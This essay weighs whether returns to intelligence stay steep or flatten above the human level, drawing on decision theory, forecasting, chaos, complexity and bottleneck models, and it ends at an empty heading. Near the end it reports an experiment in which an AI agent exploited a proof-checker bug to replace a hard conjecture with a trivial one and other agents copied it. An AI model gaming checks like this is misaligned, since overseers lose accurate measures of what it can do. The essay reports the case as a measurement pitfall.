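| Chance that the better bet is right (p) | How often she picks the worse bet | Cost of doing so | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| 75% | 25% | 50 points | 12.5 points |
| 95% | 5% | 90 points | 4.5 points |

She errs most often when an error hardly matters and rarely when it would lose her many points. She gets 25% of her decisions wrong and loses an average of 33 points per error, so she loses an average of 8.3 points per decision. If she spread the same number of errors evenly over all her decisions, she would lose an average of 12.5 points per decision.

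Thinking also takes time. Vul and colleagues suggest that a typical trial in an experiment lasts a few seconds and that considering one possibility takes a few hundred milliseconds, though they call this speculation. Suppose that acting takes 3 seconds and a sample takes 0.3, and that each correct choice earns a dollar while a wrong one loses nothing. Tossing a coin then earns $600 an hour. The best policy is to draw one sample per decision, which earns $727. Three samples earn $646, five earn $571, and 21 earn only $286, even though they raise accuracy to 73.9%.

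If people economise in this way, they should think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come next. The more money people could gain by always choosing the more likely outcome, the closer they came to doing so. The correlation was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. This supports the theory, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody measured how long a sample takes or whether people were drawing samples at all.

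That gap leaves the theory open to an objection similar to Gigerenzer's complaint about vague explanations. If a theorist may decide how much time and effort thinking takes after seeing the result, almost any error can be explained as a sensible way to save effort. The theory is only informative where someone can estimate that time and effort independently, and some errors then look more like waste. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, a third of the students who worked alone got the Linda problem wrong even though the right answer would have paid them $4, which was well worth a few more seconds of thought. Perhaps they didn't know that they needed to think harder, but in that case they still weren't making the best use of their time.

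Gigerenzer's programme offers another reason why a crude method may be a good one, which is that simple rules of thumb need little data. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) studied rules that rely on a single clue, check several clues one at a time, or give all clues equal weight, and found that a few examples are enough for substantial progress in learning them. Kahneman doubted that people think this way, and the blogger Collins, in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, quotes him as saying that the evidence for it "remains thin and contested". The distinction between saving effort and coping with scarce data is important for a designer because faster hardware does the same computation in less time but doesn't supply examples that nobody has collected.

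### How close people come to the ideal

An *ideal observer* is a calculation of the best possible performance given the information a task supplies. Headroom is the gap between that performance and a person's, so ideal-observer studies are more useful here than a count of errors.

Suppose you judge the height of a small ridge by sight, with a typical error of 3 mm, and by touch, with a typical error of 4 mm. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is an average that weights each sense by one over its squared typical error. Sight then gets 64% of the weight and touch 36%, and the typical error falls to 2.4 mm. No mind could do better with the same eyes and fingers, although a machine could have better sensors. Vul and colleagues say that people's decisions often seem much closer to the ideal in sensory and motor tasks than in higher-level reasoning.

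Some everyday predictions also look nearly ideal. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. They asked similar questions about the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the box-office takings of films. The median answers closely matched those of an ideal observer who knew the real statistics.

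Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that these predictions are averages over many people. They reproduced the averages with a simple rule of thumb in which each person knows only a small sample of cases, and as few as two were enough. Vul and colleagues accept that individuals seem to use very few samples. They describe the same pattern in experiments where people learn to sort objects into categories. The group as a whole behaves like the ideal observer, while each member seems to rely on one or a few of the possible rules.

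If the ideal guess is the average of all the possibilities, a person who instead averages k samples of them has a squared error 1 + 1/k times the ideal. The typical error is therefore 41% larger than the ideal with one sample, 22% larger with two, and 5% larger with ten. So a machine that matched the ideal observer may clearly beat each participant in a task but hardly improve on the average of all their answers.

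In some professions people do much worse. Sotala cites a survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Shanteau traced the difference largely to feedback. A forecaster soon finds out whether it rained, whereas in some fields people learn so little about their mistakes that decades of experience hardly help. Performing well by this standard doesn't mean being close to an ideal observer. Still, the list suggests that some errors come from a lack of feedback, and are neither a way of saving resources nor an artefact. A parole officer who rarely hears what became of the people he released lacks information, and more computing power would help him only if someone also kept better records.

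### What cheaper thinking would gain

If errors save effort, a mind with more computation can make fewer of them, which favours the argument for much better minds. But people could tolerate the errors because they did little harm, which favours the opposite argument. The sampling model can be used to work out which consideration is stronger in a given case.

A machine that draws samples a thousand times faster than the driver, but still takes 3 seconds per action, would do best to draw about 57 samples per decision. It would then be right 74.6% of the time and earn $890 an hour, compared with $727 for a person. Thinking a thousand times faster would therefore increase earnings by 22%, and no further increase in thinking speed could bring them above $900. If the machine could also act a thousand times faster, it would earn $727,000 an hour with one sample per decision, while making errors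 as often as a person does. In this task, thinking and acting faster increases earnings far more than correcting errors does.

The balance changes when there are more options. Vul and colleagues also considered choices among up to 32 options with only one correct answer. If every possible set of probabilities is equally likely, as they assume, the results for a single sample and for unlimited thought are:

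| Options | One sample | Unlimited thought | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 1.13 times |
| 8 | 22.2% | 34.0% | 1.53 times |
| 32 | 6.1% | 12.7% | 2.09 times |

With a million options, the perfect reasoner would do about seven times as well as someone who draws a single sample. A sensible person would draw more than one in such a case, and Vul and colleagues calculate that as many as 75 can be worthwhile when each sample takes little time. But experiments with two possible answers probably understate the room for improvement in work such as designing a drug or a machine, where the possibilities are almost endless.

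Rare disasters are another exception. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where one chamber in six holds a bullet. Someone who imagines five possible outcomes has a 40% chance of never thinking of the fatal one. If the risk is one in a thousand, that chance rises to 99.5%. In such cases, saving a little effort can be fatal, so a mind that could easily consider thousands of possibilities would gain a lot.

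Vul and colleagues suggest that a mind with few samples could protect itself by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they happen. It would then overestimate how common they are, as people are known to do. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* applies this argument to the availability bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and proposes that it may be a rational use of limited time. If that is right, a designer who removed this bias without also increasing the number of samples would make the mind worse.

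A resource-rational mind stops thinking when it expects the gain from further thought to be worth less than the time and effort. The loss from an error is therefore worth less than the time and effort needed to avoid it, but it can still be large. When a few more seconds of thought would have prevented the error, as with most questions in a psychology laboratory, the loss can't be worth more than those few seconds. A medical researcher is also being sensible when she doesn't read every paper in her field, because that would take several lifetimes, yet one of the unread papers might contain the cure she is looking for. A machine that could read them all in a day would gain something that no person has time to get. The argument for much better minds is therefore strongest where good thinking has taken more time or effort than people could give, and weakest where they could have thought longer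 but had little reason to.

If human errors come from limited computing power, a machine with more of it will avoid them only if the increase is large enough. Vul and colleagues note that there are more than 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. With a million times more computing power, a mind that can examine them all could do the same for only 17 objects. A better method might not need to examine every possibility, but such methods usually take shortcuts, and a machine that takes shortcuts will also make systematic errors, though not necessarily the same ones as people.

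## Why correcting errors may gain little, and where it gains much

A machine that makes fewer errors than people gains only as much as its task allows. Grace sorts tasks by how much room for improvement they seem to have. She expects little where people already know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, as in solving a Rubik's cube reliably, or where existing designs already provide most of the value. A fork is useful mainly because it has a handle with prongs on the end, and she supposes that today's forks are 95% as good as forks can be. If so, no fork could be more than about 5% better than today's, even if a machine improved them more than twice as fast as human designers do. Other tasks, such as forecasting the weather far ahead, leave little room because they are so hard that any mind soon gets stuck.

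Grace expects a lot of headroom in contests, where being better than the opponent is what counts, and in work where thinking takes up most of the time and finishing twice as fast is worth twice as much. She also expects it where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen, and where people use clumsy methods. She suggests that before calculators existed, someone might have predicted that they would be much faster than people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads and remembering digits doesn't look inherently hard. Her other example of a clumsy method is her own thinking about macroeconomics, which she suspects relies mostly on her intuitions about water.

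Her list leaves open how much of the world's important work has little room for improvement. Several writers have argued, each for a different reason, that most of it has little.

### Outcomes that nobody can know

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argued that few real-world tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people. In many areas they expect a high *irreducible error*, the error that remains for any reasoner because the available information doesn't determine the outcome, and they believe that "human performance is essentially near that limit" (quoted by the economist Noah Smith in his newsletter, Noahpinion).

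On this basis, they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A machine could beat untrained forecasters, or persuade people to do something harmless, without refuting either prediction.

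Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts f, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the part that better judgement could remove. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, while a perfect forecast of 70% has 0.21, an improvement of less than 5%. This improvement would also be hard to notice, because luck affects the score on any single event far more than the difference in skill does. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard deviations only after roughly 340 such events.

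But an improvement that hardly changes the score can be worth a lot of money. Suppose other people believe the 60% forecast and will sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Someone who knows that the chance is 70% gains ten cents per ticket on average. If she stakes a quarter of her money on each of 100 such events and wins 70 times, she ends up with 8.7 times what she started with. (Her advantage disappears once the other bettors learn to forecast as well as she does.)

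The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster has read. Suppose local newspapers, which no forecaster has time to read, contain information that would separate the 70% events into two groups, two thirds with a 95% chance and the rest with a 20% chance. A machine that read the newspapers would have an expected Brier score of 0.085, compared with the 0.21 that looked irreducible to people who hadn't read them. So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim needs evidence about both how random elections are and how much useful information people leave unread.

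Persuasion has a different limit, because people can refuse. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that superior intelligence would help much, citing the difficulty of talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The comparison is a little unfair, since most adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument. A persuader who reaches many people can also gain a lot while failing with nearly all of them. If 3% of a million people agree instead of 2%, that is 10,000 more people, even though 97% still refuse. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified by evidence or soon to be.

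### Chaos and long-range plans

Barak and Edelman, whose main concern is strategy, claim that there are "diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons". A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one at forecasting a few days ahead, but further ahead both do little better than the average for the season. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on moderately difficult questions, because simple rules of thumb are enough for the easy ones and even elaborate models do no better than random guessing on the hardest.

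Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Someone can test a bridge design or a piece of software when it is finished, but it may take ten years to find out whether a company's strategy worked, and the result depends on other people who are hard to predict. An AI that made long-range plans would also be competing against people with their own AI engineers and advisers. So they think an AI chief executive would have little, if any, advantage over a human one.

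The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, similarly argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. He says this works very well in mathematics and programming, but most of what matters depends on complex systems, where the gaps are harder to fill. A smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts", so someone still has to find them by observation.

The mathematics of chaos explains why looking more carefully may not help much either. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose that they double every two days. Then

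extra days of foresight = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about 20 days, however good the instruments already are, so a millionfold improvement adds only about 40.

Someone who can influence the system may not need to predict it so far ahead. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a remark usually attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Suppose that deviations in the same system double every two days, and that a controller can push it back to within one unit of where it should be. If she does this every day, it never strays by more than about 1.4 units. If she does it every 20 days, it strays by up to 1,024 units, and she would need an instrument more than 700 times as precise to match the daily corrections. A cyclist likewise stays upright by making small corrections all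 the time, though nobody could calculate a minute of steering in advance.

Control requires some way to influence events, and nobody can steer a hurricane. People can still prepare for several outcomes. A shipping company that can't tell which of two ports will close can keep contracts with both. This costs money but doesn't require a forecast, and a mind that could maintain and revise thousands of such arrangements would have an advantage even if it predicted no better than anyone else. So chaos is a good reason to doubt that a machine could carry out an intricate ten-year plan exactly as written, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could run a company well, because a good manager changes the plan as events unfold.

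One reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that gave it a large advantage, so their argument has to cover every possible strategy. Another objected to the idea that scientists work towards short-term goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it wasn't obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A machine that is good at this kind of research is already good at some plans that take years to produce results.

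### Intelligence as an efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, thinks that intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already close to it. In a series of posts in March 2026, which Smith quotes, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Roughly, it is how much skill a mind gets from a given amount of experience, and that ratio has a maximum. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Chollet accepts that smart people are not quite at the limit and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

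If people already get 95% of the skill that their experience allows, a perfect learner would get about 1.05 times as much from the same experience. If they get 50%, it would get twice as much, and if they get 10%, ten times as much. Chollet's conclusion therefore depends on this percentage, which nobody has measured, and the image of an almost perfect ball fits only if it is high. Evidence from ideal observers suggests that it is higher for the senses than for choices among many options.

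Even if efficiency is already high, the last few per cent can be valuable. Smith describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. A mirror with bumps ten times as high would still be extraordinarily flat, but probably useless for making those chips. Similarly, a small gain in efficiency can matter if a task is slightly beyond what people can do.

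Chollet had argued more broadly in 2017 that intelligence is always specialised for some set of problems. He cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, most of which have no order to discover, while a mind needs to do well only in the one that exists. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show how close people are to the best possible performance in the actual world.

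Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously and had suggested something similar a year earlier. People may be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data, forming judgements and putting them into words. He observes that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics but like a fairly smart person when he talks about where to have lunch, perhaps because no mind could recommend lunch much better than a thoughtful person does.

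But Smith thinks machines could be far more useful than people without being more intelligent in this narrow sense. They can be copied and can handle more data. Much of Zeiss's glassmaking knowledge consists of small tricks that employees use without noticing, so nobody could write down the whole process. If a factory recorded everything its workers did, an AI could look for such tricks in the recordings and suggest improvements to try.

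Smith also proposes that nature may contain regularities too complex and diffuse for a person to grasp or explain, which he calls *cloud laws*. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human language with little progress, and language models then learned to write fluently before anyone had stated them. Smith wonders whether plasma, turbulent air and economies might follow such laws. If they do, he says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computing tools could keep up with AI, because a person has to grasp a pattern before describing it to the rest of the group.

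A simple calculation shows how a pattern could be useful and still be impossible to explain. Suppose that a great many independent clues bear on a yes-or-no question, and each of them points to the right answer 51% of the time. Someone who follows the majority of the clues is right this often:

| Clues combined | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% |
| 9 | 52.5% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% |

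Each clue is too weak to include in a textbook. A person who weighed the nine best-known ones would do barely better than a coin toss, while a machine that combined all the clues would almost always be right.

Adding more weak clues soon stops helping if they tend to be wrong at the same time. Weak clues are also hard to discover, because it takes about 10,000 cases to tell a clue that is right 51% of the time from a coin toss. Medical records and written language offer that many cases, but the United States has held only 60 presidential elections. Language isn't an ideal example for Smith, since people speak well without being able to state the rules. It shows that a machine can learn a pattern nobody can write down, but not that it can learn one nobody can use.

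### Problems that take too long to compute

A further argument comes from *computational complexity theory*, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that this theory is a more reliable basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can and can't do. For some problems, the number of steps needed by every known method that always finds the exact answer grows exponentially with the problem's size. If each additional element doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about ten more elements in the same time. The size of problem a computer can solve then grows only logarithmically with its power, and the same kind of logarithmic growth limits foresight in a chaotic system.

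Gwern breaks the argument into steps and considers each one questionable or false. The steps are that most tasks that matter are hard in this sense, that even the best mind can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, that slightly larger problems bring only slightly larger rewards, and that slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, shows that theorems about the worst case don't describe the typical one. In the worst case, the problem quickly becomes practically impossible to solve as the list grows. Yet people have used computers to find the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length,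 which is close enough for a company planning deliveries.

That last figure also supports the case for diminishing returns. If existing programs find routes within 0.0474% of the best one, a superintelligence with unlimited computing could shorten them by no more than that. Good approximations can make a hard problem manageable while leaving very little room for improvement, so we can't infer how much a better mind would gain on a task from how hard it is to solve exactly.

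People can also often change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor. And complexity theory deliberately ignores how fast a particular computer runs, though speed matters a great deal in practice. The time two machines need can grow exponentially at the same rate as problems get larger, even if one machine does in a morning what takes the other a year.

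The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to AI that designs better AI. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the square root of 2, which is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. Gwern replies that this can't be right as it stands, because the AI could copy itself to get one 100% as intelligent. A more sensible version of Naam's claim is that each further gain in intelligence takes more computing than the last. In that case, an AI with access to more computing could keep improving.

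Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, suggested that because some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers, the people who work on them need not fear running out of work, at least for now. Gwern answers that Go is computationally hard too, and machines already play it far better than people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* still called complexity theory "a decent heuristic", especially when it concerns the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. A result showing that approximate answers are hard to find on average in drug design or AI research would be real evidence of a limit. The travelling salesman example, as Naam notes, is about exact solutions.

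### Waiting for something other than thought

In many projects, thinking is only part of the work. Smith quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who explains the small economic effect of recent AI by bottlenecks such as governance and other "frictions". A *bottleneck* is an input other than thinking, such as experiments, materials or permission, that limits the result. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

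1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If thinking takes up 30% of a project's time, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.37 times as fast. Instant thought would make it 1.43 times as fast, so a ten-year project would still take seven years. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, instant thought makes the project ten times as fast. Grace therefore suggests that, if headroom is limited, science might have a brief golden age and then be extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck. She doesn't expect medicine to be one of those fields.

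The formula treats the other 70% of the project's time as fixed, but better thinking might reduce it. A researcher who chose her experiments more wisely might need only half as many. If experiments took up all of that 70%, halving them and making thought instant would make the project 2.9 times as fast, twice the speedup the formula gives. Thinking faster doesn't bring this gain unless it also leads to better choices. How much time a more intelligent researcher could save depends on how many of today's experiments are unnecessary, and she may save almost none on a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

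### Long chains of steps

The cases so far show how a large improvement in thinking can have a small effect. But when a single mistake can ruin a long task, a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of steps a system can complete. By the formula Sinha and colleagues used, a system that is 99% reliable at each step can complete about 10 steps before its chance of overall success falls to 90%, and one that is 99.9% reliable can complete about 105.

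The same effect came up in a LessWrong discussion, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*. The post that opened it argued for diminishing returns near the human level, partly because halving the rate of error again and again gives smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. A commenter replied that the returns don't diminish if we measure how many steps of reasoning someone can string together. Both are right about their own measure:

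| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 1 |
| 75% | 25 points | 2.4 |
| 87.5% | 12.5 points | 5.2 |
| 93.75% | 6.25 points | 10.7 |

Another commenter pointed out that when he picks up the wrong object from his desk, he puts it down and picks up the right one. People also check their work. Someone who makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of them before they do harm is effectively 99.9% reliable, and gets the same tenfold increase in length without being any more intelligent. A more reliable machine should therefore gain the most where nobody can check or undo a step, and less in fields such as aviation, where people have spent decades building checks into the work.

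Long chains of steps can also make a machine hard to train. Barak and Edelman consider a system that learns by trial and error and receives a reward only at the end of a task. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the end, but only about 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step task do. The system then has almost no successes to learn from. Unless developers can reward partial progress, this kind of training may therefore work worst on the tasks where reliability would help most.

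### Contests

In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, and the stronger player's advantage grows over a match. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, rated 3358. Komodo's expected score would be 0.94 per game, and if we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Even a 35-point lead, which gives only a 55% chance of winning a single game (ignoring draws), gives about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games.

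Business can work in a similar way. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profit is only a few per cent of their revenue. Suppose a company takes in $100 million, spends $97 million and keeps $3 million. If better planning cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by nearly half, to almost $4.5 million. It can keep the extra money, or lower its prices and take customers from rivals who can't afford to match them.

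The winner's gain may not benefit anyone else. Grace notes that in a zero-sum contest AI could beat people easily without getting more out of the situation than people did. She imagines brilliant artificial prosecutors facing equally brilliant artificial defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before. She also points out that people will have tools. In late 2022, she wrote, an independent AI artist would have worked much faster than a person could in 2015, but hardly faster than a person using the latest image generators. The value of an advantage therefore depends on whether the other side can get it too, and how soon.

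Luck also limits how much ability helps in a contest. In chess the better player usually wins, but an election or a product launch may depend on events that neither side could foresee, and then even a large difference in ability shifts the odds only slightly. The case for steep returns to ability is strongest in contests that involve little luck, last many rounds, and let the winner of one round use its gains to improve its chances in the next.

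### Problems that nobody can solve yet

A mind slightly better than the best human would usually add only slightly to what humanity can do, but Grace describes an exception. Suppose we could rank mathematical problems by difficulty, and several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a level 10 problem either, however many people work on it. The first AI to solve one is only a little better than the best mathematician, but on this measure it has passed all of human society.

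A true threshold can be hard to tell from a shortage of attempts. Suppose a proof needs an idea that each capable mathematician has a one-in-a-million chance of having in any year. A thousand mathematicians would need about a thousand years on average to find it, while a million copies of an AI with exactly the same ability would have a 63% chance of finding it within one year. In this case the problem was within reach of human intelligence and only needed more attempts. But if the problem requires a level 10 mind, a million copies of a level 9 mind won't solve it. Smith reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle in 87 years, but the result by itself doesn't show whether the problem needed greater intelligence or just more attempts.

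We also can't infer from a threshold how valuable the discoveries beyond it are. If many important discoveries are at level 10, a small improvement on the best humans yields a great deal at once. If the next important ones are at level 15, the same improvement yields only a few theorems, and the returns look flat until a much better mind exists.

### The same improvement on different tasks

The table below applies a tenfold improvement to each type of task, using the invented values from the calculations above and a few starting points added for illustration. Although the factor is the same throughout, thinking ten times faster and making a tenth as many errors are different achievements, and a machine might manage one without the other.

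| Task | What improves tenfold | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an event with a 70% chance | Error in the forecast, from 10 points to 1 | Brier score of 0.220 | Brier score of 0.210 |
| Improving something already 95% as good as possible | Shortfall from the best possible | 95% | 99.5% |
| Exact solution where each element doubles the work | Computing power | 50 elements | 53 elements |
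| Ten-year project with 30% thinking | Speed of thinking | 10 years | 7.3 years |
| Predicting a system where errors double every two days | Precision of measurement | 10 days ahead | 16.6 days ahead |
| Contest between equals | Odds of winning | 50% of games | 91% of games |
| Chain of steps with 90% overall success | Errors per step, from 1% to 0.1% | 10 steps | 105 steps |
| Problem just beyond the best human | Ability, if the step crosses the threshold | Unsolved | Solved |

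## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Someone who believes in steep returns above the human level and someone who believes in flat ones can read the same list of human errors and both feel confirmed. Evidence favours a view only to the extent that it is more likely if that view is true:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if returns are steep) / P(evidence if returns are flat)

Natural selection favors obeying probability theory only where it helps survival and reproduction, so we would expect an evolved mind to make mistakes on either view. Suppose mistakes are certain if returns are steep and 95% likely if returns are flat. Someone who starts with even odds and then observes mistakes multiplies the odds by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which raises the probability of steep returns from 50% to 51.3%.

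A longer list of biases hardly helps. If each bias were a separate piece of evidence of this strength, 45 of them would raise the odds to 10 to 1. But once we know that people neglect base rates, we expect them to have other weaknesses whichever view is right, so each further bias is weaker evidence than the first. Finding that people make no errors at all would have been far more informative, since with the numbers above it would have refuted steep returns. The errors we do find support steep returns only slightly, because they were 95% likely on the opposing view as well.

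Human success is no better as evidence for flat returns. Anyone who can ask about returns to intelligence already belongs to a species clever enough for science, so achievements such as landing on the moon and eradicating smallpox may be equally likely on both views. If they are, they don't change the odds between the two views.

### Observations that would count

Better evidence would come from observations that are much more likely on one view than on the other:

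| Observation | If returns stay steep | If returns are flat |
|---|---|---|
| Value the best experts lose, where researchers know the best choice | Large | Small |
| Gain from each step of ability near the top of the human range | At least as large as lower down | Much smaller than lower down |
| Effect of correcting one bias and changing nothing else | Much better outcomes | Fewer errors, similar outcomes |
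| Effect of improving a system that already beats the best humans | Outcomes keep improving | Outcomes level off |
| Share of the gain that survives rivals and bottlenecks | Most of it | Little of it |

*Regret* is the value lost by a choice compared with the best choice available. Researchers have to judge each choice by what the person knew at the time, since even the best judgement sometimes turns out wrong. They also need to know the best choice, which mostly limits them to games and small artificial problems. Large regret shows only that better choices are possible, not that the next increase in intelligence would improve them much.

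The slope near the top of the human range is better evidence about the next step up, because it is closest to that step. Comparing experts with ordinary adults isn't enough, because most of the gain might come in the lower half of the gap between them. Pay can also mislead. If clients all want the best negotiator, she may earn ten times as much as the second best while getting them only slightly better deals. Studies of earnings therefore need a separate measure of what people achieved.

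To test a single bias, researchers could randomly choose half of a bank's loan officers, teach them to use base rates, and compare the two groups' losses on bad loans. Both groups would need the same files and the same time per file, or the experiment would partly measure the effect of working longer. Even if correcting one bias helped little, correcting several at once might help much more. Suppose a project succeeds only if three separate judgements are right, and biases leave each with a 50% chance of being right. The project then succeeds 12.5% of the time. Correcting one bias raises this to 25%, while correcting all three raises it to 100%. Biases can also cancel out. An investor who overestimates her chances but is too afraid of losses may take about the right amount of risk, and correcting only the fear could lead her to take ruinous risks.

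Systems that already outperform people provide the most direct evidence, since using them requires no extrapolation from the human range. Their gains from each further improvement after passing the best humans, and the computing each improvement took, matter more here than the size of their lead.

Rivals complicate the measurement of any gain. A company that plans better than its competitors may grow at their expense, so researchers would have to look at the whole industry, and look again once everyone has the same tool. Bottlenecks are harder to separate from flat returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and L people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing, research capacity can't exceed

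L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is close to 0, every task is indispensable, and the limit is about 1/(1 − α) times what the people could do alone, just as instant thought makes a project with 90% thinking ten times as fast. If σ is 0.5, the limits are as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that unlimited computing can achieve, compared with people alone |
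|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 95% | 400 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |

In this model, more computing eventually stops helping, but a more capable system that can do 95% of the tasks instead of 90% quadruples the limit on how much it can help. So a company that finds extra computing no longer speeds up its research hasn't shown that returns to ability are flat. It would also have to find that a system able to do more kinds of task doesn't help.

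### Advantages that look like better thinking

If five independent results were each twice as likely under steep returns as under flat ones, together they would turn even odds into 32 to 1 in favor of steep returns. They would be much weaker evidence if the same measurement error affected all of them.

One such mistake is to credit intelligence with results that came from speed, memory, data or numbers. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the superhuman results of current models come solely from speed and memory. Repeated attempts can also mislead. A system that solves a problem in only 3% of attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If someone can recognise the right answer, the system will look far better than a person who tries once and succeeds half the time.

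A fair comparison would give people and machines the same number of attempts, the same time and the same information. Giving them the same information is almost impossible, since nobody can read everything a language model learned from. It may be easier to compare two versions of a machine that differ only in how well they think, although developers usually change the amount of data and computing at the same time.

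Tests with a maximum score can make steady progress look like diminishing returns. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. It treats this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But a system that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points. A rise from 44% to 60.1% would remove 29% of a system's errors, and a rise from 86.4% to 90% would remove 26%, which is nearly the same rate of improvement. The rise in spending is better evidence that progress is getting more expensive. However, it is weak evidence about research done by AI, because people did most of the research in those years.

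Test designers also tend to choose questions that current systems fail and to replace a test once systems pass it. Scores on a single test therefore rise and then level off whether or not overall AI progress is slowing. Genewein and colleagues recommend *benchmark stitching*, which uses statistics to place the results of many tests on one scale.

A scale without a maximum can mislead in the opposite direction. The research organisation METR measures AI by its *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Like the time between failures, the time horizon could become infinite without the system being infinitely intelligent. Ord notes that such a system might still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas, and that other systems could solve much harder problems of the same kind.

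Researchers also prefer tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Good results there may not carry over to law or management. AI systems can also exploit automatic checkers. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have mistaken this for a sudden leap in mathematical ability. But a test that includes only questions people can answer can't show how far a system has surpassed people.

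Finally, a machine that beats one person may not beat a group. If five doctors each diagnose a disease correctly 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. A machine that is right 92% of the time beats each doctor but loses to the panel. The doctors can also use software, which complicates the comparison. Genewein and colleagues observe that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one first. One standard they consider, but don't adopt, is whether a system performs practically as well alone as it does with a large group of people.

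### Committing to a curve in advance

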